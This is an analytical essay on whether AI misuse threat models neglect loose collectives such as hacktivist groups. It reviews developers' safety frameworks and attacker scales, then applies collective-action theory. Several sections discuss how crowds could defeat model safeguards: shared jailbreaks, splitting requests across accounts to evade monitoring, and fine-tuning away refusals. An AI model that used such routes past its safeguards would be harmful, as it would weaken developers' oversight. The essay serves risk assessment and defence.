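# Loosely Coordinated Groups in Threat Models of AI Misuse

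## What a loose collective is and what an AI threat model does

AI misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm. AI developers' safety policies focus on its most serious forms: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and attacks on computer systems. Discussions of who would misuse AI in these ways are mostly about either a hostile state with money and trained staff or a lone individual who uses a chatbot to do what used to take a team.

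Many groups fit neither description. Hacktivist collectives, which hack or disrupt computer systems for a political or social cause, can have thousands of participants and no leader. Online extremist networks circulate propaganda and encouragement among people who never meet. Hobbyists alter freely downloadable AI models and share the results, many of them with no harmful purpose. AI risk assessment may neglect these groups, but this is hard to check, partly because "group" can mean five friends in a flat or fifty thousand strangers on a messaging app.

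### What a threat model contains

A threat model is an explicit account of who might cause a harm, how, and with what skill and resources. AI developers borrowed the practice from computer security and national security. In *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, describes how analysts trace pathways from a model to a severe outcome. They identify which tasks an adversary would hand to the model, which of the model's abilities would matter, and what other tools the adversary would need.

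The US National Institute of Standards and Technology proposed a more fixed format in its draft guidelines, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025). Under the guidelines, a developer draws up "threat profiles" before it trains a model. Each profile names the actor, the chain of tasks that leads to the harm, how relevant the model's abilities are to each task, and the harm itself. The developer considers the actor's motivation in the next step, when estimating how likely the harm is. Together, the two steps cover actor, intent, route, capability and harm.

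A threat model can describe an actor in detail. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), for example, describes a crime syndicate of about ten people with about $1 million. The syndicate is an affiliate of a ransomware operation and uses another gang's software to lock victims' files until they pay. It specialises in breaking in through flaws in public-facing web applications, and it owns its attack infrastructure but has no prior access to the victim. Some members may handle the software while others negotiate or launder the money. Each detail excludes some possibilities, such as a bribed insider, so readers who disagree with the model can identify the specific assumption they dispute.

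Most AI threat models try to estimate uplift, which is how much more an actor can do with an AI system than without it. NIST cautions that a model usually helps with only some of the steps needed to cause harm, and that many harms also require physical infrastructure or a means of distribution. Existing tools may also serve the actor better. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the policy of one developer that sets its risk thresholds by how far a model would "uniquely enable" a harmful scenario, which is a stricter test than whether the model would help.

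To limit uplift, developers rely on safeguards against harmful use, such as trained refusals, filters, account monitoring and bans. Many of these no longer work with an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's thesis at Tsinghua University, points out that after such a release the developer can no longer update filters, withdraw access or watch how people use the model. Users can also change the model's behaviour, including its refusals, by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a small set of examples. Open-weight release is thus one channel of capability diffusion, the spread of an ability from a few well-resourced actors to many as it gets cheaper and easier to use.

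### Why the choice of actor matters

The same model capability can belong to several threat models. NIST gives the example of automated discovery of software flaws, which a criminal organisation and a nation state would use differently, so each needs its own profile.

The difference affects how evaluators design tests. Zhang argues that nobody can reliably interpret an evaluation result without knowing which actor the evaluators had in mind, and gives two hypothetical examples. In the first, a radicalised microbiologist with graduate training works alone for some months in a shared university laboratory, on less than $1,000. This person already knows the science, so a model that answers factual questions adds little. The test should instead measure whether the model helps people with real expertise to plan. In the second, a criminal gang of five has $50,000 to $1 million and a few days. Its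 members use AI tools well enough but know little about their target, so the test should measure whether the model speeds up their research on it over several sessions. The same AI system could therefore look harmless in the first test and dangerous in the second.

The choice of threat model can also reverse policy preferences. Anyone who fears that terrorists will build biological weapons has a reason to oppose open-weight release. But military programmes have probably built most of the worst such weapons, as the AI researcher Ngo argued in *Reframing AGI Threat Models* (2024), and states will have capable AI whatever anyone releases. Someone who fears states might therefore want more openness, for the sake of defence. A post on the forum LessWrong, *evolution of my ai safety threat models*, draws the same distinction. Open release adds to the risk from small malign groups, and identity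 checks on users might help, whereas the danger from a state or a large company lies in centralisation. A loose collective does not fit neatly into either category. Open release helps it, as it helps terrorists, but identity checks screen one customer at a time, and a group that shares what it gets needs only one member who passes.

The choice of everyday defences also depends on the actor. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) pairs hacktivists with controls that keep services available and reduce what outsiders can access, because hacktivists typically deface websites, leak data and mount denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website or network with traffic so that legitimate users cannot reach it.

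The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) leaves open how to define uplift that accumulates across a population of novice attackers, as opposed to uplift that helps a single actor achieve a large-scale attack. This question is hard to avoid for a loose collective, because each volunteer may gain very little while the victim faces the combined effect. NIST advises developers to consider how many malicious actors may exist. This partly helps, but a count does not distinguish a hundred people who coordinate from a hundred who have never heard of one another.

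### Four features of a loose collective

A loose collective is a group with open or fluid membership, a shared name or cause, and shared tools, but no one who can give binding orders.

Open membership means that people can join with little or no approval. The number of members may be unknown, and their ability varies widely. *An Adaptive Multi-Layered Honeynet Architecture for Threat Behavior Analysis via Deep Learning* (2025) describes many hacktivist groups as loose networks of volunteers with varying skill, and says their attacks are harder to predict than those of professional criminals or states.

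Some members of a loose collective have more influence than others, even though nobody can give binding orders. Somebody runs the chat channel, somebody writes the software, and a few people have more say when the group picks a target. The group is still loose because a volunteer can ignore a proposed operation and return the next week, which a soldier or a gang's employee cannot do.

A shared name or cause lets strangers act as a group and lets outsiders see them as one. It also lets one person act under the name while most of the others object, so any count of "attacks by" such a group is a little suspect.

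The members of a loose collective share tools, which distinguishes them from an audience that merely agrees with the collective. A tool may be a program, a guide, a list of targets or a fine-tuned AI model. A few skilled people make it once, and many unskilled people use it. If AI changes anything for loose collectives, shared tools are a likely place to see the change.

Cybersecurity analysts already have terms for loosely organized attackers. In STIX, a standard language for exchanging information about cyber threats, the standards body OASIS (2025) distinguishes an "organization", which has formal governance, from a "group", an informal collection of people without it, such as a distributed hacker group. STIX also ranks attackers by resources, from individual to government, and two of the lower levels have no formal leader. A "club" is a lasting circle of volunteers, such as activists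 who swap tips on a blog. A "contest" is a short-lived and perhaps anonymous effort that ends once its participants reach a single goal. In *Threat Actor items*, a 2016 OASIS drafting message, a contributor proposed that "contest" should also cover publicly announced "operations", and cited OpIsrael, a call for volunteers to attack Israeli websites and networks.

### From lone actor to state

The scale below runs by command, meaning who decides what happens. Size and danger do not rise steadily along it.

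| Type | Who decides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Lone actor | One person, who plans and carries out the attack without help in the act itself | The student who stabbed the British MP Stephen Timms in 2010 |
| Closed cell | A few people who know one another and plan in secret | The two men who left bombs on German trains in 2006 (the bombs failed) |
| Loose collective | Each participant, under a shared name and with shared tools | Anonymous, the hacktivist collective |
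| Hierarchical organisation | Leaders whose orders bind the members | Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo underground in 1995 |
| State | A government, through its military and intelligence services | Unit 26165 of Russian military intelligence |

The ends of the scale are far apart in cost. Zhang puts the cost of the Timms stabbing at $75 at most and that of Aum Shinrikyo's sarin programme at roughly $69 million in 2026 dollars. *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (2026), citing Microsoft, reports that Unit 26165 has already used language models for scripting and for research on satellite communications and radar relevant to Ukraine. Ordering by command makes a difference in the middle of the scale. Zhang's own ranking of organisations combines headcount and structure, from a cluster of up to four people to an institution of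 a hundred or more, so a thousand volunteers without a leader would have the headcount of the highest level and the structure of a low one.

Two boundaries on the scale are blurry. The definition of a lone actor excludes only help in the act. The student who stabbed Timms acted alone, but she had spent months listening to the online sermons of Anwar al-Awlaki, a preacher tied to al-Qaeda. A leaderless network can therefore be recorded as a series of lone actors. The same people can also change type from one operation to the next, so it is often safer to classify the operation than the group. For instance, a few of a collective's regulars might plan a break-in privately while everyone else floods the target's website.

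A front group presents itself as independent activists, but a state runs or directs it, so it falls outside the scale. In 2015 a group that called itself the CyberCaliphate knocked the French broadcaster TV5Monde off the air and posted Islamic State slogans. Three years later Britain's National Cyber Security Centre listed the name among those used by Russian military intelligence hackers. From outside, a front group can look identical to a loose collective, and it may attract sincere volunteers, which makes the two even harder to tell apart. The distinction matters for any estimate of uplift, because a state's hackers start from a much higher baseline than volunteers do. A researcher who mistakes a front group for a loose collective will overrate what volunteers can do.

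### What the claim of neglect amounts to

"AI threat models neglect loose collectives" bundles together three questions that evidence can answer separately:

1. Do published threat models leave such groups out?
2. Can such groups do harm that lone actors and states could not do, or would not?
3. Does AI change what such groups can do?

There is a reasonable case that hacktivists matter little in AI threat models. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) describes them as less well funded and less technically capable than other attackers, and says they typically deface websites and leak information. The Frontier Model Forum reserves its members' frameworks for severe, large-scale harm and gives tens of billions of dollars in economic damage as a benchmark. By that standard, leaving hacktivists out looks sensible. It would be a mistake if loose collectives could cause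 harm on that scale, or if no one was responsible for addressing serious harms that fall below it.

AI may well make every type of actor more capable, so a finding that it helps a collective's members proves little on its own. Analysts also need to show that AI helps them as a collective in a way that it doesn't help other actors. AI could even make collectives less necessary, if one person with an AI system can do the work of a crowd.

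### Kinds of evidence

Reading published threat models can settle whether they omit loose collectives. Theory and case histories bear on whether these groups cause distinctive harm. Before-and-after studies of countermeasures also help, since they can show what a group depended on.

*The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) offers a way to sort evidence on the effect of AI. For an AI system X and a malicious use Y, it separates plausibility (can X do Y at all?), performance (how well does X do Y?) and observed use (do people use X for Y in practice?).

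Evidence that a threat is plausible comes mainly from red-teaming, in which experts play the adversary and try to make the system misbehave. A single success is much more informative than a failure, because a better prompt or an added tool might have made the failed attempt work.

Performance studies measure quality, cost and reliability against the alternatives. In one field experiment that Goldstein and Sastry cite, researchers sent letters to 7,132 US state legislators, some written by people and some by a language model, and the legislators answered the model's letters only a few per cent less often. Such studies are valuable because they make this comparison. In 2023 students at MIT got chatbots to suggest four potential pandemic pathogens, which drew attention from policymakers, but the study did not test whether the chatbots did better than a search engine. Later studies that did measure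 uplift had more mixed results. Ethics also limits this research, because no one can responsibly give real propagandists a new tool to see how well they use it.

Observed use is the most direct evidence for a threat model, but also the least complete. It comes from companies' monitoring of their own services, journalists, open-source investigators, and incident databases. It can show that a threat model focuses on the wrong actor. Goldstein and Sastry recount that in the 1980s, US government analysts feared public encryption code would let the Soviets into American networks, but the threat that emerged was criminals using encryption to hide. However, people conceal misuse, the cases that are discovered may differ from those that aren't, and people may use future models differently.

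Loose collectives are hard to assess with this framework. The framework can reduce uncertainty only about uses that somebody has thought of, and it lists the actor as an explicit heading only under observed use, next to application and frequency. A performance study with individual volunteers measures only individual performance. Company records consist of accounts, so a collective may appear as scattered users with no visible connection. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) reviews abuse reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and concludes that attackers mostly use language models to speed up existing work and rarely for novel attacks. Such reports would not cover volunteers in a collective who run an open-weight model on their own machines.

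## Which actors existing AI threat models name

This section reviews published threat models to see whether they omit loose collectives. The most influential ones are part of AI developers' safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous capabilities a company tests for and the precautions it will take when a model acquires them. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, counted twelve companies with such a framework in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Two broader documents are also relevant. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) tells developers how to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* is an international panel's review of the evidence.

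### Novices, funded teams and states

Developers mostly describe potential misusers by their skill and money. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the lowest threshold for chemical and biological weapons is a model that could significantly help "individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a weapon of a known type. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets nearly the same threshold, a model that could give a novice with basic relevant training meaningful help beyond what the tools of 2021 offered.

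The actors become more capable as the thresholds rise. At Anthropic's next level, which concerns novel weapons, the actor is a well-resourced team, such as one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes. OpenAI's equivalent actor is an expert who wants to develop a new kind of threat. Among Anthropic's current thresholds, only the one for AI that automates the work of top research teams mentions users "backed by top-tier states".

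None of Anthropic's four thresholds is about cyberattacks, the harm most associated with hacktivists. OpenAI has cyber thresholds, but they describe what the model can do and mostly don't specify who is using it. A model reaches the "High" level if it removes bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, for instance by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. This threshold would cover a hacktivist collective as well as a criminal gang. OpenAI gives examples of malicious users only in an appendix on safeguards, where it mentions professional hackers who automate their attacks and terrorists who consult a model about a biological weapon.

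OpenAI's text dates from April 2025 and may soon be replaced. In August 2026 the company said it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Two weeks later, OpenAI still used the old thresholds when it announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra was the first to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity.

OpenAI wrote a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the EU. Its middle cyber tier covers models that give substantial uplift to "small organizations". OpenAI probably did not mean to exclude informal groups, but the phrase suggests a handful of people who work together, and an evaluator who took it literally would not test uplift to a channel of several thousand strangers.

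The same framework has a category for harmful manipulation, which includes coordinated campaigns to sway public opinion. Of the framework's categories, this one fits loose online networks best. It is also the least developed, because OpenAI has not set risk tiers for it and thinks monitoring after release will probably work better than testing beforehand.

The EU code covers the same four categories as OpenAI's second framework: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; manipulation; and loss of control over the AI itself. It refers to lowering barriers for "malicious actors" and leaves the details to each developer's risk scenarios. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is more specific about cyberattacks, reporting that criminal groups and state-associated attackers already use general-purpose AI for them. For biological and chemical weapons, it discusses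 how AI could help novices.

| Document | Who might misuse the model | Harm | Closest match to a loose collective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Individuals and small teams with basic training; well-resourced teams; state-backed users | Chemical and biological weapons; threats from automated research | "Individuals or groups"; a remark about large numbers of users |
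| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, version 2 (April 2025) | Novices; experts; professional hackers; terrorists | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks | Cyber thresholds that apply to any user |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) | Novices; experts; small organisations | As above, plus manipulation | Coordinated manipulation campaigns, with no risk tier |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.0 (September 2025) | Actors with low to medium resources | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | The same broad phrase |
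| EU code of practice (2025) | "Malicious actors" | Cyberattacks, weapons, manipulation | The same broad phrase |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* (its summary) | Criminal groups; state-associated attackers; novices | Cyberattacks; biological and chemical weapons | Criminal groups |

Some of this wording, such as "individuals or groups," is broad enough to include loose collectives. But an evaluator has to turn the wording into a test, and the natural test of "individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" is to give a few such people access to a model. That test could miss what a loose collective can do.

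Threat models exclude more through their definitions of severe harm than through their lists of actors. In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and it tracks only harms that are immediate or impossible to remedy. Its Frontier Governance Framework has a much lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, but the harm must come from a single incident. Thirty small attacks by a network's sympathisers over five years would not meet either definition, even if the total harm were large.

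Developers address smaller harms outside their safety frameworks. Anthropic points to its usage policy and its research on societal impacts. OpenAI used to treat persuasion as a risk category in its Preparedness Framework and now handles it through usage rules and investigations of misuse. Both companies also publish reports on accounts they have banned. Staff who investigate abuse can therefore still come across loose collectives that the frameworks omit. The omission affects testing before release and the decision whether to release a model.

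### Hacktivists as thieves

One developer, Anthropic, did name hacktivists in version 2.0 of its policy, from October 2024. It listed them with criminal hackers, terrorist organisations and corporate spies among the attackers that its security had to stop from stealing a model's weights, the trained parameters that make up the model. The misuse thresholds in that version did not mention hacktivists. Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026, and version 3.4, still the current text on 2 December (Anthropic, 2026), does not mention them in either context. OpenAI does not name hacktivists in its thresholds or in its examples of malicious users.

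Google DeepMind has also become more specific about who might steal its models. Version 3.1 of its framework, from April 2026, raised the security standard for misuse risks to a new "Security Level 2+". According to the analysis *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, this level adds protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state actors. Rijo (2026), in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*, reports that it applies to three types of capability. Most hacktivist groups are not well resourced, so they probably fall under the older, lower standard.

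Hacktivists belong on the list of actors who might misuse AI for cyberattacks, because they want to attack computer systems. For weapons, there is a decent reason to count them as thieves and not as misusers. Someone who misuses a model to build a biological weapon has to want mass death, and hacktivists seldom do. They could still contribute to a catastrophe without wanting one, because a group that stole a model to embarrass the company and then published it would make it available to everyone, including people with much worse intentions.

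Another change to Anthropic's policy is more relevant to the threat from a crowd. In May 2025 the company removed sophisticated insiders from the attackers that its security standard at the time had to withstand. It explained that the relevant threat models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons involved large numbers of users with access to an unguarded model. Anthropic thought a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past a model's safeguards on almost any request, was more likely than theft to give them that access. So at least one developer has considered the number of users, but it did not discuss whether they help one another.

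Omissions like these can spread from one document to the next. Goldstein and Sastry list ways to choose which malicious uses to test for, such as asking experts, studying past incidents, reviewing existing risk taxonomies and considering what worries policymakers. A researcher who relies on taxonomies or on policymakers' worries will inherit whatever those leave out. Studying past incidents is a better way to catch these omissions, because hacktivists have a long public record.

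### Where two attacker scales would put a loose collective

Much of the vocabulary for model theft comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by Nevo and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation. They divided attacks into five levels and matched each with a security level that should withstand it. Google's "2+" refers to that scale, and Anthropic says its higher thresholds call for security roughly in line with RAND's level 4.

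| Level | Kind of operation | Roughly what the attacker can muster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur attempts | One capable person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Opportunistic efforts by professionals | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | A hundred people with varied expertise, a year, up to $10 million |
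| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | A thousand people with exceptional expertise, several years, up to $1 billion |

Headcount, time, skill and money all rise together on this scale, so, like Zhang's ranking of organisations, it has difficulty placing a thousand volunteers, who have the headcount of level 5 and perhaps the budget of level 1. For the theft of a well-guarded file, amateurs add very little, so it makes sense to ignore the headcount and rate the best small team the collective could put together, usually at level 2 and occasionally at level 3. For floods of traffic, harassment or propaganda, each extra participant adds something, so the scale would underrate the collective. RAND's work was about theft, and this is a reason not to apply its levels to misuse in general.

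*Threat Models* (2024), by the AI security testing company Irregular, presents a matrix for AI misuse. Its six rows are types of actor: people with no technical skill, technical people who are not security experts, niche experts such as a cybercrime organisation, cybersecurity experts, nation states, and AI models that act by themselves. Its three columns are kinds of uplift. An "expertise upgrade" lets actors do what they previously lacked the skill for, a "scale upgrade" lets them act at greater volume, and the last column covers the creation of tools for third parties.

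The matrix is useful because the uplift differs by actor. The expertise upgrade lets a technical non-expert run an attack from start to finish, gives niche experts access to better-defended targets, and makes new kinds of threat possible for a nation state. In the tool column, people without technical skill gain access to the best existing capabilities, while technical actors gain an automated attack tool.

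A loose collective would span several of Irregular's rows. Most members of a hacktivist channel would be in the lowest two, with perhaps a few niche experts and occasionally a real security professional. The collective's distinguishing feature is that shared tools pass from builders near the top to users near the bottom. The tool column comes close to describing this, but each cell in the matrix belongs to one type of actor, so the matrix can't record that the builder and the users are part of the same group, or that the users can tell the builder what went wrong.

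### Whether the extremes cover the middle

A defender of the frameworks can admit all this and still argue that a separate threat model for every type of group would be wasted effort. Novices have the most to gain from a model, and states are the best at getting around its safeguards. Safeguards that hold against both should also hold against everyone in between, including hacktivists.

This is a good argument when actors can be ranked on a single scale, so that whatever stops the strongest also stops the rest, and when the safeguards stop the strongest.

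Model theft meets the first condition reasonably well. Security that can stop ten professionals working for several months will also stop any small team a collective can assemble. The main exception is an insider, because a movement with thousands of sympathisers may have one on the company's staff. The argument also works where the developer has removed the dangerous ability from the model, because the number of people who ask for it then makes no difference. OpenAI lists one way of doing this, filtering the training data, among its possible safeguards.

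For weapons of known types, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong case about "individual users and relatively small teams". At higher thresholds, the case should also cover well-resourced teams and eventually states. Anthropic adds that it cannot make guarantees when attackers keep adapting. A collective of several thousand people is not a relatively small team, so the initial recommendation doesn't cover it. Many safeguards stop working once a model's weights are released, so open-weight models have little of this protection.

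Even if a closed model had very good safeguards, a loose collective could still differ from both a novice and a state in four ways.

A loose collective could split its effort over many accounts. OpenAI suggests testing how many accounts a red team can create without detection, and whether identity checks stop a banned user from coming back at scale. Both tests assume one actor behind many accounts. The members of a collective are separate people with their own names, payment cards and histories, so they would pass an identity check. OpenAI also lists the monitoring of aggregate usage patterns, which might catch volunteers who all make similar requests. Volunteers who each ask for a different, harmless-looking piece of a task would be harder to spot. But somebody has to divide up the task and put the answers together, and a crowd with nobody in charge is bad at that, so splitting probably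 helps a closed cell or a state more than a loose collective.

Sharing is a more serious problem. A safeguard that stops 999 out of 1,000 people looks excellent if they are strangers, but if they share a chat channel, the one who succeeds can post the result, and the safeguard has then failed for all of them (the next section gives the arithmetic). Sharing helps a state much less, because a state can pay skilled people to get past the safeguard, and it doesn't help a lone novice, who has nobody to copy from.

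One way developers can defend against shared jailbreaks is to fix them quickly. Anthropic's plans from October 2024 describe rapidly retraining its filters after someone discovers a new jailbreak, and OpenAI proposes to measure how long such repairs take. If a group shares a jailbreak in an open channel, the developer's staff can join and read it too, which helps them respond. Repairs do nothing about harmful answers that members have already saved and passed on.

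The other defence is to find the weak points before the crowd does. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method for finding jailbreaks that would match or exceed the combined findings of its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to report weaknesses and has hundreds of participants. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) says the company met this goal in October. Anthropic had built an automated system and compared it with the bounties run against its biological-weapons filters between 20 April and 11 September.

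This is the best evidence for the defence, because a developer used the abilities of a crowd as its standard and then beat them. But it covers only biological weapons, and the participants were bounty hunters, who report to the company. Members of a collective share their findings with one another, so one person can build on another's partial success. Finding a weakness also helps only if the developer can fix it. A closer test would let a few dozen testers pool everything they found for several weeks and then measure what the least skilled of them could do.

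The number of people taking part in a campaign matters even if none of them gets past a safeguard. The lowest cyber tier in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework includes help equivalent to publicly available resources. For one person, that help adds little beyond what a web search would provide. It could help a campaign with 5,000 volunteers a lot if 4,000 of them would otherwise have given up at the first error message. A test of whether novices can complete a serious attack would miss this effect, and so would a test of experts, who don't need the help. Both tests measure uplift per person, not the number of people who take part. OpenAI's concern about the volume of existing cyberattacks partly covers this effect, as long as evaluators count crowds of amateurs as well as automated attacks by professionals.

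The last difference is persistence after arrests and bans. OpenAI's monitoring includes blocking accounts and referring cases to the police, which work by removing people. Removing a lone actor can end the threat, but when a collective loses a member, the others keep the name, the tools and whatever that member learned. States also persist, and they replace staff more easily than volunteer groups replace members, so a safeguard that could stop a state would not need to rely on bans. Persistence is therefore a weak objection to the strictest standards in the frameworks and a stronger one to the standards for individuals and small teams, which can rely on detection and bans.

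## Theory: what kinds of harm a loose group is suited to

Whether a thousand loosely connected people are more dangerous than one skilled person depends on what they are trying to do. They can send abusive messages in far greater numbers, but they are much worse at keeping a secret. Social scientists have studied why people contribute to a shared effort when nobody can force them to, and how a group's results depend on what each member contributes. Most of this work predates modern AI and covers ordinary groups, such as protest movements and students solving puzzles, so applying it to AI misuse takes some extrapolation.

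### Why people join without orders

The standard argument that large voluntary groups are hard to sustain comes from the economist Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). If a campaign succeeds, everyone who wanted it to succeed benefits, including those who did nothing. In a large group one person's contribution makes no noticeable difference, so a self-interested member does better to let others do the work (free riding). Olson saw two remedies, coercion and rewards that go only to contributors, and both need an organisation that can monitor its members and reward or punish them. Nobody in a loose collective can coerce anyone, and status is about the only reward on offer, so Olson's argument implies that such groups should barely exist.

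Oliver and Marwell's *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action* (1988) offers one explanation for why such groups do exist. Olson's claim about size holds when the cost of the benefit grows with the number of people who share it. Suppose members of a university department buy computer terminals for everyone to use. A department of ten needs five terminals and a department of 100 needs fifty, so each $500 terminal does a tenth as much for its buyer in the larger department. But when a benefit costs the same however many people enjoy it, a larger group is more likely to contain somebody willing to pay for it. A fine-tuned AI model is this kind of benefit, because it costs its maker the same whether ten people download it or ten thousand.

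A larger group may need fewer contributors. In an example from Oliver and Marwell, the users of a computer system want a $125 program and are willing to give $5 each on average. If they would all give the same amount, it takes 25 of them. If the amounts vary with a standard deviation of $1, a group of 100 needs at least 20 contributors, a group of 1,000 needs 17 and a group of 10,000 needs 16, because bigger groups contain more unusually generous people. Oliver and Marwell leave out the difficulty of coordinating the gifts, but the example suggests that a collective's shared tools could depend on a few enthusiasts, whose number need not grow with the membership.

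Free riding also matters less when people enjoy taking part. *The Logic of Connective Action* (Bennett and Segerberg, 2012) uses the term "connective action" for protests such as Spain's *indignados* movement of 2011, which drew between 6 and 8 million people while keeping parties and unions at a distance. People pass on their own versions of an easily adapted slogan, such as "we are the 99 per cent", and get recognition from friends for doing so. Because they find sharing rewarding in itself, the network can grow without an organisation to recruit and pay them.

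Bennett and Segerberg add that most such networks fail badly. Their successful cases were mostly lawful protests, where joining takes an afternoon. Recognition from friends may not outweigh the risk of arrest, so connective action probably explains a collective's outer circle, the people who repost and cheer, better than it explains those who commit crimes.

### How a small change can start or stop a riot

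The risk of joining in often falls as more people do it. Granovetter (1978) modeled this in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*. In his model, each person has a threshold, the share of the group that must already have joined before that person will. If F(x) is the share of people whose threshold is x or lower, and r(t) is the share who have joined by time t, then r(t + 1) = F(r(t)). The process stops when F(r) = r.

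Granovetter imagined a crowd of 100 people in a square, with one person at each threshold from 0 to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. The person with threshold 1 joins after seeing one rioter, the person with threshold 2 joins after seeing two, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 is replaced by someone with threshold 2, the instigator still breaks the window, but nobody joins, because everyone else needs to see at least two rioters first. Although the crowds differ by only one person, an observer would probably conclude that the first was full of radicals and the second full of decent citizens.

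The jump also occurs when thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25. Almost nobody riots when the standard deviation is small, and the number of rioters rises gradually to about six as the standard deviation approaches roughly 12.2. Just above that point, nearly everyone riots.

The outcome also depends on who happens to turn up. Granovetter supposed that every crowd is a random 100 people from a large city with the original, evenly spread thresholds. There is a 37% chance that a crowd contains no instigator, and a 14% chance that it contains exactly one instigator but nobody with threshold 1. So more than half of these crowds produce at most one rioter, even though the spread of thresholds in the city never changes. Loose collectives issue many calls to action, and if they work like this, a run of failed calls is weak evidence that the next one will fail.

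AI could lower people's thresholds by making it easier to join or making joining seem safer. In the crowd where the riot stopped at one person, lowering everyone's threshold by one would bring in all 100 people. If the lowest threshold after the instigator's had been 20, the same change would have done nothing. So we could learn little about crowds from an experiment that measured how much AI changed the average person's willingness to join. Automated accounts that passed for early joiners could also fill a gap in the sequence without changing anyone's threshold.

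### Three kinds of task

What a group can do together depends on how its members' efforts combine. The psychologist Ivan Steiner classified group tasks this way in 1972, as *Group Performance and Leadership* (Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck, 2012) recounts. The economist Hirshleifer's *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983) drew the same distinctions for public goods, and its names for two of the types are easier to remember. In the formulas below, N is the number of members, p is the chance that a given member succeeds, and q is the chance that a given member fails in a way that ruins the task.

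| Task | What decides the result | Formula | Example | As the group grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | The sum of all efforts | N × average contribution | Mass harassment | Result rises steadily |
| Best-shot | The single best effort | 1 − (1 − p)^N | Finding a way past a safeguard | Chance rises, then levels off |
| Weakest-link | The worst member or step | (1 − q)^N | Keeping a plan secret | Chance falls |

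Loose collectives are best suited to additive tasks. The clearest example is a volunteer denial-of-service campaign, which loses only one share of the work when a volunteer loses interest. Groups still fall short of the sum of their members' abilities. In Ringelmann's weight-pulling experiments, published in 1913, people pulled less per head as the group grew, largely because they did not all pull at the same moment. People also make less effort when nobody can tell who did what, as is usual in an anonymous crowd. Steiner's formula, as Jorgensen (1973) gives it in *Group Size*, is that actual productivity equals potential productivity minus such "process losses". Shared software can remove some of the losses from poor timing, but probably does little about the reduced effort.

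In a best-shot task, one success is enough. If 1,000 members each have a 0.1% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999^1000, or 63%. If each has a 0.5% chance, it is 99%. So a safeguard that stops 999 people out of 1,000 will probably fail to stop at least one member of a group that size, and that member can then share the result.

The formula has some experimental support. *Two Models of Group Behavior in the Solution of Eureka-Type Problems* (Lorge and Solomon, 1955) applied it to an older study of students solving logic puzzles alone or in groups of four. On one puzzle, 3 of 21 individuals succeeded, which implies a 46% success rate for groups of four, and 3 of the 5 groups (60%) solved it. On another, the formula predicted 33%, and 2 of the 5 groups (40%) succeeded. No individual solved the remaining puzzle, so the formula predicted that no group would, but 3 groups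 did. With only five groups, this is weak evidence.

The formula also assumes that the group recognises the right answer when one member finds it. In a 1954 study of US Air Force crews that Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck describe, groups failed to adopt a correct solution in about one case in ten when the pilot had found it, and in a third of cases when the low-ranking gunner had. A group can check that a program works by running it, whoever wrote it, but a subtle flaw in a plan is harder to spot, and the group may well pick the loudest member's plan.

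In Hirshleifer's analysis, voluntary groups under-provide best-shot goods more than any other kind, because each person can leave the job to someone else. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer found the most free riding in these tasks. Each member's chance of success, p, may therefore shrink as the group grows. But it would have to shrink a lot to cancel the advantage of numbers. If 10,000 members each have a 0.01% chance, there is still a 63% chance that at least one succeeds.

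Secrecy, however, gets harder as a group grows, because one leak is enough to ruin a plan. If each person who knows has a 1% chance of leaking, five people keep the secret with 95% probability and 100 people with 37%. For 1,000 people the chance is about one in 23,000. Hirshleifer found that people free-ride less on weakest-link tasks, because each knows that their own failure could ruin the whole effort. This should help a closed cell much more than an open channel, where members cannot know who else is there and an informant can join as easily as anyone.

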